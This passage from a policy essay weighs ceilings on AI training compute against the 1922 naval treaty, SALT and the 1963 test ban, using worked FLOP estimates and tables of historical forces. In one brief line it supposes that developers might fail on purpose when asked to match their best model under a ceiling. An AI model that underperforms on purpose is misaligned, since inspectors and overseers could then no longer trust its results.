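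For AI, the reply depends partly on how quickly compute grows. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If the largest training runs grew at that rate, the leader would reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in about 16 months and the follower in just under four years. After three years the leader would want to run 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP and would have to cut that almost fivefold to comply. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is therefore deep relative to the trend, even though it is shallow relative to plans at signing.

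*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which specify ceilings: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. In the worked example, the two at 10^27 would bind nobody in the first year. Scher and colleagues proposed the ceiling of 10^24 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They set it slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, giving up an easy start so that the limit would bind at once.

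A state that can forecast its own growth will ask for a ceiling above its future plans as well as its current ones. If it fails, it can press for a higher number once the ceiling starts to constrain it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold in domestic regulation should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. That makes sense for a threshold that triggers extra scrutiny, but a ceiling that rose with the frontier would never bind. A state has much more reason to seek a high ceiling at the start if raising it later requires every party's consent.

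Better algorithms weaken the case further, because they let a state do more under a fixed ceiling. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, as assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP four years after signature would do what took 1.6 × 10^28 at signature. The ceiling would still slow the leader, which by then would have wanted a run nearly twelve times larger. But a state that signed to keep dangerous abilities out of reach might find that the treaty had only delayed them.

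A treaty could deal with this by lowering the threshold as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would monitor smaller runs, from 10^22 FLOP up, partly to learn when the thresholds need adjusting. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on general AI capabilities or on spreading training across many sites. Without one of these measures, the abilities a high ceiling was meant to prevent could become possible below it before it constrained anyone.

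### Checking a limit against chips, power and announced runs

A government can exaggerate its plans without buying the chips and electricity they would require, so negotiators can compare a proposed ceiling with what the state's developers have ordered. Using the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a state says it plans a run of 10^27 FLOP but its developers have ordered only 20,000 of these chips, the run would take about four years. The plan is probably a bluff, and a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not constrain that state.

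Power contracts are a second check, and they are hard to hide. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them and pass 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. Newer chips would get there sooner. A developer that has signed for that much power could soon reach the limit, even if its government says it has no plans for a run that large.

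These figures give an upper limit on a country's largest run, since developers also use chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a country's total chip stock is a poor guide to its largest run. Announced runs help narrow the range, though companies also make announcements to impress investors. The most useful evidence is a single developer's chip orders, with delivery dates, for one site or for several sites joined by fast links.

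*The Closing Window* proposes that states track chip production closely so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. The same records would give negotiators a shared estimate of what each state could have trained without the treaty. If chips already on order would take the leader past 10^27 FLOP within two years, a ceiling at that number is a real concession, even though no run reaches it yet. Developers cancelling those orders after their governments sign would be much better evidence of a binding limit than a clean compliance record.

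## How were naval and nuclear ceilings set against planned forces?

Governments have cancelled orders on this scale before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Japan gave up battleships that their shipyards were still building, and Britain cancelled four new ones. The nuclear agreements of the 1970s required less, and critics complained that they let both superpowers build what they had planned anyway. We know roughly what each side had, planned and later built under all of these agreements, so we can use them to test whether states ever accept a ceiling that makes them give up forces they have or plan to build.

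### Battleships in 1922

In 1921 the three largest navies were racing to build capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers). An essay in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) put Japan's naval spending at nearly half of its national revenue, against less than a tenth in the United States. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), the British Admiralty had found that it could neither sustain the race nor risk stopping while others continued.

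American admirals still wanted treaty limits high enough for the ships they planned to build. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, gives a lower figure of 820,000 tons for the American fleet, which would have let the Navy finish the building programme Congress approved in 1916.

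Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, overruled the admirals. His "stop now" plan would end construction at each navy's existing strength, counting the ships it had and giving some credit for work already done on unfinished ones. He announced it on the conference's opening day, 12 November 1921, with a list of ships for each country to scrap. The American list included fifteen unfinished capital ships, some more than 80% complete, on which the government had spent over $330 million, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921).

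The table compares the Navy's request with Hughes's scrapping list and the final treaty, whose text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The scrapping figures count unfinished ships at the size they would have been when completed.

| Capital ships, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling the General Board proposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
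| Scrapping Hughes proposed | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Ships kept at signing | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Treaty ceiling | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Hughes asked the three navies to scrap about 1.88 million tons, more than the 1.38 million they kept. Japan also dropped eight ships it had planned but not started. The ceiling was close to existing strength and about half of what the American admirals had asked for.

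The final terms were a little less strict than the proposal. The United States could finish two of its fifteen ships, Britain could build two new ones, and each country could turn two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. Fanning concludes that the treaty's ten-year building holiday was a sham. That seems too harsh, because even with these exceptions the United States had to give up eleven of the fifteen.

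It is harder to say how many of the ships Congress would have paid for without a treaty. Fanning thinks Hughes realised that the public would not support large naval spending, and that refusing a deal would have meant gambling on Congress to fund the ships. The real sacrifice was probably smaller than the tonnage suggests. But a ship that is 80% complete is cheap to finish, so Congress might well have paid to finish some of them.

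### Japan's 70 per cent

The treaty's ceilings put the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, which allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage. Japan's naval planners had demanded at least 70%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Under the final ceilings, the gap between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

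Hughes defended 60% as a measurement of existing naval strength. In a State Department telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, he wrote that existing ships and work in progress gave a ratio nearer to 10:5 than 10:6, so the offer was already generous. He warned that if countries argued from "general assumptions of national needs", they would go back to competitive building. A count of ships is much harder to dispute than a claim of special needs, which any government can make.

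Hughes also knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. On 2 December, Herbert Yardley's secret codebreaking office in New York deciphered a cable in which Tokyo told its delegation to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a Department of Defense history which warns that perhaps a fifth of its story is doubtful.

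In return, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship, which Hughes had wanted scrapped. It also won a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific, which Braisted describes as the condition for its consent to the ratio. Many American officers thought the freeze made the Philippines impossible to defend. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, also saw an advantage in the ceiling because it would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat.

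France asked for far more than it had. The day after the three powers settled their ratio, its delegates claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each. The Spectator (1921) reported that it was unclear whether they meant it. France backed down within days and accepted a ceiling of 175,000 tons, half of what it had claimed.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Hughes had also wanted to cap the total tonnage of smaller surface warships, at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. This part of his plan collapsed because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need against them. Negotiators could agree only on a maximum size for each ship. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but there was no limit on how many a navy could build.

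Hardly any existing cruiser came near 10,000 tons. Most displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and American and British cruisers had usually carried 6-inch guns. The largest were Britain's *Hawkins* class, at 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. But the ceiling did follow the leader's plans in this case. American officers had been planning 10,000-ton cruisers since 1920, and Hughes took his figure from the General Board's advice.

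The 10,000-ton maximum soon became the standard cruiser design. In 1923 Japan began four large cruisers, and the British naval staff recommended building seventeen of 10,000 tons. In the United States, the General Board asked for sixteen and Congress authorised eight. Engineers in all three countries struggled to fit heavy guns, powerful engines and enough armour within the limit, and by 1926 a senior British official was suggesting smaller guns. The navies kept building to the limit anyway, presumably because a smaller ship might have to fight a rival's full-sized one.

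At Geneva in 1927 the three powers tried to limit total cruiser tonnage. The United States proposed at most 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, but the British wanted at least seventy cruisers, or about 600,000 tons. The General Board regarded any ceiling above 400,000 tons as practically no limit. The conference failed, and by February 1929 the United States had 23 heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorised.

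A limit on numbers finally came at London in 1930. Hansard (1930), the record of the British Parliament, gives the terms for cruisers with 8-inch guns:

| Heavy cruisers | Plans before the treaty | London limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 15 by 1936, with an option on three more |
| Britain and dominions | 18 | 15 |
| Japan | 12, with more expected | 12 |

Britain and Japan already had as many heavy cruisers as the limit allowed, so they gave up only future ships. The United States had to cut its programme by at least five, but could still build more than Britain. The gap left in 1922 had taken eight years to close, and by then each navy had a large cruiser programme to protect.

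### Launchers and warheads in SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years it would freeze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action, which complemented a treaty on missile defences and gave the two sides time to negotiate further. These are the numbers, from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*:

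| Launchers | United States, base level | United States, limit | Soviet Union, base level | Soviet Union, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos on land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
| Tubes on submarines | 656 | 710 | 740 | 950 |

The base levels included launchers under construction. A side could exceed its base level for submarine launchers only by retiring an older launcher for each new one.

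The United States accepted lower numbers because the agreement left out the areas where it led. The OSD Historical Office points out that American missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads, and that the agreement did not limit warheads. It also left out bombers, and the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union. Washington had already decided not to build more silos, so the freeze on them stopped only the Soviet Union, which was still building. Even so, Henry Kissinger's office, in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) for the Moscow summit, expected critics to object that the agreements did nothing to reduce the offensive threats the country faced.

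American effort was already going into multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. By 1976 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles in its silos, each with three warheads. If the other 504 silos held single-warhead missiles, the whole land-based force carried:

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads

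With one warhead per missile, the same silos would have held 1,054 warheads, so the United States had roughly doubled its land-based total without adding a launcher.

The American advantage in MIRVs did not last. Kienenger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each. The United States, as the leading state, had kept its best technology out of the agreement and then faced the same technology in a larger number of Soviet silos.

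### Vladivostok and SALT II

President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, dealt with some of these omissions at Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed on equal limits of 2,400 delivery vehicles, which now included heavy bombers as well as missiles, and 1,320 systems with MIRVs. They also agreed to ban new land-based launchers, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

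The limit of 1,320 was slightly above what the Pentagon intended to build. The United States planned 550 Minuteman III missiles, 496 Poseidon missiles on existing submarines and 240 missiles for ten new Trident submarines, a total of 1,286. The United States was already below the limit of 2,400 total delivery vehicles, and the Soviet Union was somewhat above it.

Critics on both left and right called the accord a licence to build. Schlafly, a partisan opponent of the talks, objected in *Ford Foreign Policy Debate*, a conservative attack on Ford's record, that he had spoken of a limit of 1,320 MIRVs when the number referred to missiles. Her arithmetic was right. Only 440 Minuteman IIIs were needed to carry 1,320 warheads, and the United States already had 550. A force of 1,320 missiles would carry 3,960 warheads at three per missile, or 13,200 at ten.

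Ford and Kissinger answered that the Soviet Union was building quickly and might have gone far beyond 2,400. A ceiling limited the Soviet force that American planners had to prepare for, and the two sides could then negotiate a lower one.

The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, did go somewhat lower. It would have cut the total to 2,250 by the end of 1981, and it set a limit of 1,200 on missiles with MIRVs. It also restricted how many warheads each type of missile could carry. The two governments exchanged figures for their forces when they signed:

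| | United States | Soviet Union | SALT II limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |

The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 delivery vehicles, about a tenth of its force, and the United States 33. The critics had a much better case on MIRVs, since the Soviet Union could add 60% to its MIRVed force and the United States 15%.

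The Senate never voted on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the Soviet Union never had to make its cut. Both governments broadly kept to the other limits until 1986, while their warhead totals continued to rise. In 1991 the START treaty set much lower limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. It drew on counting methods from the SALT years, which supports Ford's defence, though the end of the Cold War probably did more to make those cuts possible.

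### When did a ceiling cost something?

Only some of these ceilings ratified existing plans. The battleship ceiling forced all three navies to give up ships. The 1972 freeze stopped Soviet silo construction but left American silo plans unchanged. The cruiser size limit fit existing plans, as did the MIRV limit for both sides.

The general staffs did not set the 1922 ceilings. Hughes went against most of the Navy and relied on a small group of officers who were more open to limits. All three governments also wanted to save money by cancelling ships. AI developers, however, expect large profits from their next models, so a government that cancelled a training run would give up revenue as well as capability. A compute ceiling therefore lacks the savings that were one of the battleship treaty's main attractions.

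States shifted their effort to weapons the treaties did not count, and a ceiling is much less useful when those weapons are close substitutes for the ones it counts. The 23 heavy cruisers in the American programme of 1929 came to about 230,000 tons, little more than a third of the 618,000 tons of unfinished capital ships on Hughes's list, and a cruiser could not fight a battleship. An extra warhead could destroy a target as well as the first one, so MIRVs more than made up for the missing launchers.

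Training compute has some close substitutes. Even if a treaty counted later training as well as pre-training, developers could let a finished model work longer on each question, look for better methods or use distillation. At least for tasks such as programming and mathematics, these would probably work more like MIRVs under limits on missile launchers than like cruisers under limits on battleships.

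### What carries over to compute

SALT was easier to verify than a compute ceiling would be. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's checks, so inspectors never had to visit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but the photographs will not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

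A compute treaty would therefore need closer access than SALT did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single hidden cluster of that size would pose little threat. But inspectors would have to find and register nearly every larger cluster, which would be difficult.

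Each unit of compute also gains capability faster than each missile did. MIRVs tripled the warheads on a Minuteman missile, but engineers needed years to develop and install them. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, as in the earlier examples, a fixed amount of compute can do three times as much after about 19 months. Missile tests were also visible from outside the country, and under SALT II, once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Outsiders can't observe a better training method in this way. The superintelligence proposal would restrict the research itself and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations, which is a much weaker check than observing missile tests.

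Breakout would also be quicker than under the naval treaty. A navy that had scrapped a battleship needed years to build another, and its rivals could see it being built. Cancelling a training run leaves the chips in place. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that had been serving customers could pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so a treaty that limited only training runs would give much less warning.

Hughes's method of starting from measured strength might still be useful. Negotiators could take each state's largest completed training run, add some credit for data centres under construction, and base the limits on the total. The naval treaty could list every ship by name and tonnage because each government knew what the others had. AI developers often keep their training compute secret, so states would have to disclose past runs before using this method.

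AI states would also need to agree on the unit of measurement. At Geneva in 1927, American delegates learned that Britain had measured its battleships in "legend tons" rather than the treaty's standard tons. By Braisted's account, the British fleet actually came to about 604,000 tons, which made the ratio closer to 6:5:3 than 5:5:3. A compute treaty could raise the same problem with how to count 8-bit operations. The counts could easily differ by a factor of two, far more than the 10 percentage points that Japan and the United States bargained over in 1921.

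## Did the 1963 test ban forbid only what its leaders no longer needed?

Under SALT I, the United States could keep adding warheads because the agreement counted only launchers. Nine years earlier, the nuclear powers had faced a similar complaint over the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground if no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing state's borders, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains.

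The treaty did not limit how many tests a state could hold or how many bombs it could own. France and China, which were catching up, refused to sign. They argued that the leaders had banned a testing method that latecomers still needed but the leaders no longer did. If they were right, a state that leads in AI might one day try to ban large training runs once it no longer needs them.

### The French and Chinese objections

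France had exploded its first bomb in 1960, and China had not yet tested one. On 31 July 1963 China denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It repeated the charge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first test. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their monopoly and "tie up the hands and feet of all peace-loving countries". It added that the United States had held several dozen underground tests since the treaty.

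China's counter-proposal went much further than the treaty. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, China proposed that all states destroy their nuclear weapons. The first steps would include closing foreign military bases and ending all tests, even those underground.

The Ministère des Affaires étrangères' *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) told embassies how to defend France's own testing plans. It argued that the Russians and Americans had already held so many powerful tests that they could stop testing in the atmosphere without endangering their security, while still improving their weapons underground and building more of them. President de Gaulle had been more dismissive at a press conference in July, where he said the agreement "cannot inconvenience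 anybody, and in any case, not us", as reported in Time's *Cold War*.

Neither government was a neutral critic. Sinha (1964), in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, judged China's disarmament proposals a tactical cover for building its own bomb. He quoted Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, who told Japanese journalists that tests were "necessary for China's prestige as a first-class nation". Sinha was an Indian official writing little more than a year after India and China had fought a border war, so he had his own reasons for suspicion. Even if he was right about China's motives, its criticism of the treaty could still have been correct.

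### Who had tested, and where

The totals in this table come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which runs to 1996. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| | Atmospheric, before the treaty | Atmospheric, after the treaty | Underground, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 496 |
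| Britain | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 160 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three signatories had exploded 457 bombs in the environments where they then banned testing. France and China, which refused to sign, had together exploded four. France tested in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s and China until 1980.

The signatories differed in how ready they were to move underground. The United States had resumed underground testing in September 1961, after a three-year moratorium, and atmospheric testing the following spring. Britain had no underground site of its own and had been using the American one in Nevada since 1962. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before it signed.

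France already had an underground site in the Sahara, but the agreements that ended the Algerian war required it to leave, and its new range in the Pacific would not be ready for several years. The first explosion there took place at Moruroa on 2 July 1966 (Damoclès, *Des décennies de mensonges et de désinformation*, 2015). China had never conducted a nuclear test, and underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones. A ban on atmospheric testing would therefore have hindered both countries more than it hindered the United States.

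In his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 25 July 1963, Kennedy acknowledged that signing the test ban would end one of France's ways of learning about nuclear weapons. He offered to explore alternatives that might make the French tests unnecessary. Three days earlier, *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy* had described an argument then circulating in Washington that de Gaulle would sign only if the United States gave him the technology he would otherwise get from testing.

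### What the American military thought it was giving up

In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, were still arguing that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead in every area of nuclear weapons. This suggests they thought the country still had something to gain from atmospheric testing. They accepted the treaty in August, for reasons given in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

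They had set four conditions for a treaty:

- The Soviet Union should have no important technical advantage that the United States could not overcome under the ban.
- Successful cheating should not seriously upset the military balance.
- Withdrawal should be simple.
- If a treaty failed on either of the first two conditions, it should bring enough benefits elsewhere to compensate.

They judged that the treaty did not meet the first condition. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful bombs and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. The Soviets, however, could probably close the American lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. Both sides would also be unable to study some effects of nuclear explosions or test finished weapons in realistic conditions.

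The Chiefs accepted these losses partly because they had never thought the most powerful bombs very important, and they considered the existing types adequate. They also counted on political gains, above all a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China. They asked for four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better detection of foreign tests.

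The method was therefore still useful to the United States, but it could do without it. The first two safeguards would keep American weapons improving by other means. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with a history of the talks, Burr and Montford (2003) conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

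### Fallout, inspections and hopes of hindering China

Fallout better explains why the treaty covered the atmosphere. The three powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. An American test in 1954 exploded with almost twice the force its designers expected. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, and one of them died. That May, President Eisenhower complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He and Kennedy faced years of protest, and moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout.

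It is harder to explain why underground tests stayed legal. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had both sought a ban on all tests, and negotiators in Geneva worked on one from late 1958 until early 1962. A government that wanted to ban only a method it had outgrown would probably not have spent years trying to ban underground tests too.

Those talks failed over inspections. Scientists from both sides had agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. In late 1962 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested two or three. The two sides were then at most four visits a year apart, but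 they also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

US Air Force analysts had made agreement harder by overestimating the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made more inspections seem necessary. Their work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light. Khrushchev also resisted inspections because, he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe the same obstacle in other arms talks. Once negotiators left out underground tests, inspectors were no longer necessary, and the final round took 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

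Some Americans had wanted from the start to exempt underground tests. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, but the Secretary of State rejected the idea as politically impossible. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (June 1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that a ban on all tests would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed explosions too small to detect and provided for on-site inspections. Because the Soviets resisted inspections, Kennedy avoided a fight with his own military over a full ban, which he might well have lost.

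The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders keener to reach some agreement, which helps explain the test ban's timing but not why they chose this one.

China was right that one American motive was to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and his advisers thought that a treaty would at least isolate Beijing. They also considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond when the American negotiator raised the subject. In October 1962 a senior CIA official had predicted that China would continue its programme despite a treaty, and China tested its first bomb two years later.

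The leaders wanted to hold latecomers back, and they chose a ban they could accept. But they had also tried to ban underground tests, and their own officers saw real drawbacks to stopping atmospheric tests.

### Why more than a hundred other states signed

Burr and Montford count 108 countries that signed the treaty in the following years, though states without nuclear weapons would have had little reason to welcome it if it merely protected a monopoly. Most of them gave up almost nothing by signing, and the ban reduced the fallout that reached their people. Iraq was one of the first to sign. At the United Nations in October 1963, its delegate credited pressure from non-aligned countries for the treaty but regretted that underground tests remained legal.

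Some states also had diplomatic motives for signing. Time reported that Israel, which was working on a bomb, wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt, and that East Germany wanted recognition as a sovereign state. India and Pakistan also signed. A state that signed could still pursue nuclear weapons, because the treaty allowed underground tests. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts also thought such a state could build a crude Hiroshima-type bomb without testing, although it would need tests for a thermonuclear weapon.

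States far below a ceiling on training compute might accept it for similar reasons, so their signatures would be weak evidence that it was fair to the states trying to catch up.

### How an AI leader could ban large runs it no longer needed

Suppose the leader in the earlier example has completed its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then proposes a ceiling of 10^26. It can still use the finished model to design experiments, look for better algorithms and write training data for smaller models. It can also improve those smaller models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. The follower, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, has no such model. If its runs grow 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the ceiling in about 16 months and have to stop at a size the leader has already passed.

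A rough formula shows how much a leader would give up by freezing the size of its runs. Let c be the yearly growth in run size without the treaty, and m the yearly gain from better methods:

share of progress kept = log m ÷ (log m + log c)

With c at 2.5 and m at 2, as in the earlier examples, the leader keeps about 43% of its progress. If AI systems took over much of the research and raised m to 10, the leader would keep about 72%. The formula assumes that developers can find better methods without large runs. If some methods can be tested only at full scale, the leader would keep less.

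If the leader no longer needs large training runs, a ceiling on their size would do less good than the test ban did. Atmospheric tests were harmful in themselves, so moving them underground protected people even while the arms race continued. A large training run harms nobody until someone uses the model or it acts on its own. If the leader can build an equally dangerous model with smaller runs, the ceiling makes the world little safer and still slows the leader's rivals.

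The follower might also find it easier to switch methods than China did in 1963. Training methods spread when researchers publish them or change jobs, and a follower that can copy them benefits from the same substitutes as the leader. Reinforcement learning would not get around the ceiling if the treaty counted all of a model's training. But better algorithms and AI-run research are even harder to observe than underground explosions were, so negotiators might again ban only what they can observe.

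Other states could look for several signs that a leader no longer needs large training runs. One would be that its models keep improving while its largest runs stop growing, even though it has enough chips for bigger ones. This would be only a hint, because a developer can train efficient models for sale while still planning larger runs.

Negotiators could directly test whether a proposed ceiling forbids only what the leader no longer needs by asking the leader's developers to match their best model with a new one trained entirely under the ceiling. If they could and the follower's developers could not, the ceiling would restrict the leader much less than the follower. The test would have to count the compute spent on any larger model that supplied training data or answers, since the follower would not have one. Developers might also fail on purpose, so inspectors would need to see their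 research records.

The leader's conditions for signing would also show where it expected progress to come from, as the Joint Chiefs' safeguards did in 1963. A government that accepted a ceiling on large runs but insisted on unlimited AI-run research would suggest that it expected to advance through that research. Negotiators could ask it to limit the research as well. A refusal would not prove that it no longer needed large runs, since such limits are hard to verify and would set any developer back considerably. But if it agreed and accepted the inspections needed to enforce the limits, it would be restricting its substitutes for large runs as well as the runs themselves.

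## Would a threshold freeze the present lead?

In 1963 France and China objected that the nuclear test ban suited states that had finished their testing. Chinese commentators made a similar objection in September 2026, when American AI executives called for slower progress. American officials feared instead that the United States would slow down and China would catch up. Each side's fear is justified under some treaties but not others, because a limit on the size of training runs affects a lead very differently from a ban on research.

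### Chinese and American fears in September 2026

The argument began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" and that their governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought this could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. He also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

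The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and interviewed experts who agreed. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that Xin Qiang of Fudan University thinks AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes industry analyst Ma Jihua, who thought American firms wanted others to slow down "while they keep running".

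These critics had a point about the package they were judging, which combined slower American progress with tighter curbs on China. Amodei himself presented preserving the American lead as one of its merits. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to compute. But none of this shows that a treaty binding both countries would hold China back.

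China's foreign ministry called such talk "fearmongering", and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, took that as a rejection of slowing down. Singer doubted the rejection was permanent, since Chinese companies may find more evidence of danger in their own models. About two weeks later, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

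Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Bessent had earlier predicted that China would not pause, but neither ABC News nor the Global Times quotes China's foreign ministry as refusing a pause that would bind both countries.

Some supporters of a strict treaty agree that the United States would lose its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists this among the costs of its draft treaty. Its authors accept the cost because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

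### Four designs and what they do to a lead

The table shows where different treaties would leave the leader and the follower from the earlier example after three years. Their largest runs start at 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP and, by assumption, would both grow 2.5-fold a year without a treaty. The ceiling equals the leader's latest run, and the growth cap is 50% a year. In the last row, the leader controls the licences and refuses the follower any run above 10^26 FLOP.

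| Design | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Follower's largest run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4.7 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 10 to 1 |
| Fixed compute ceiling | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 to 1 |
| Ban on capability research and larger runs | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10 to 1 |
| Cap on growth rates | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 to 1 |
| Licences run by the leader | 4.7 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 47 to 1 |

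A fixed ceiling narrows the lead. The follower reaches the leader's size after two and a half years, and from then on the leader can stay ahead only through better methods. The follower takes the lead if its own methods are better.

A ban on capability research comes closest to what the Chinese critics feared. Developers keep what they have and nobody builds anything better, so the gap stays where it was when the ban began. But the ban freezes the gap only if it also stops the follower from improving by copying methods the leader already uses.

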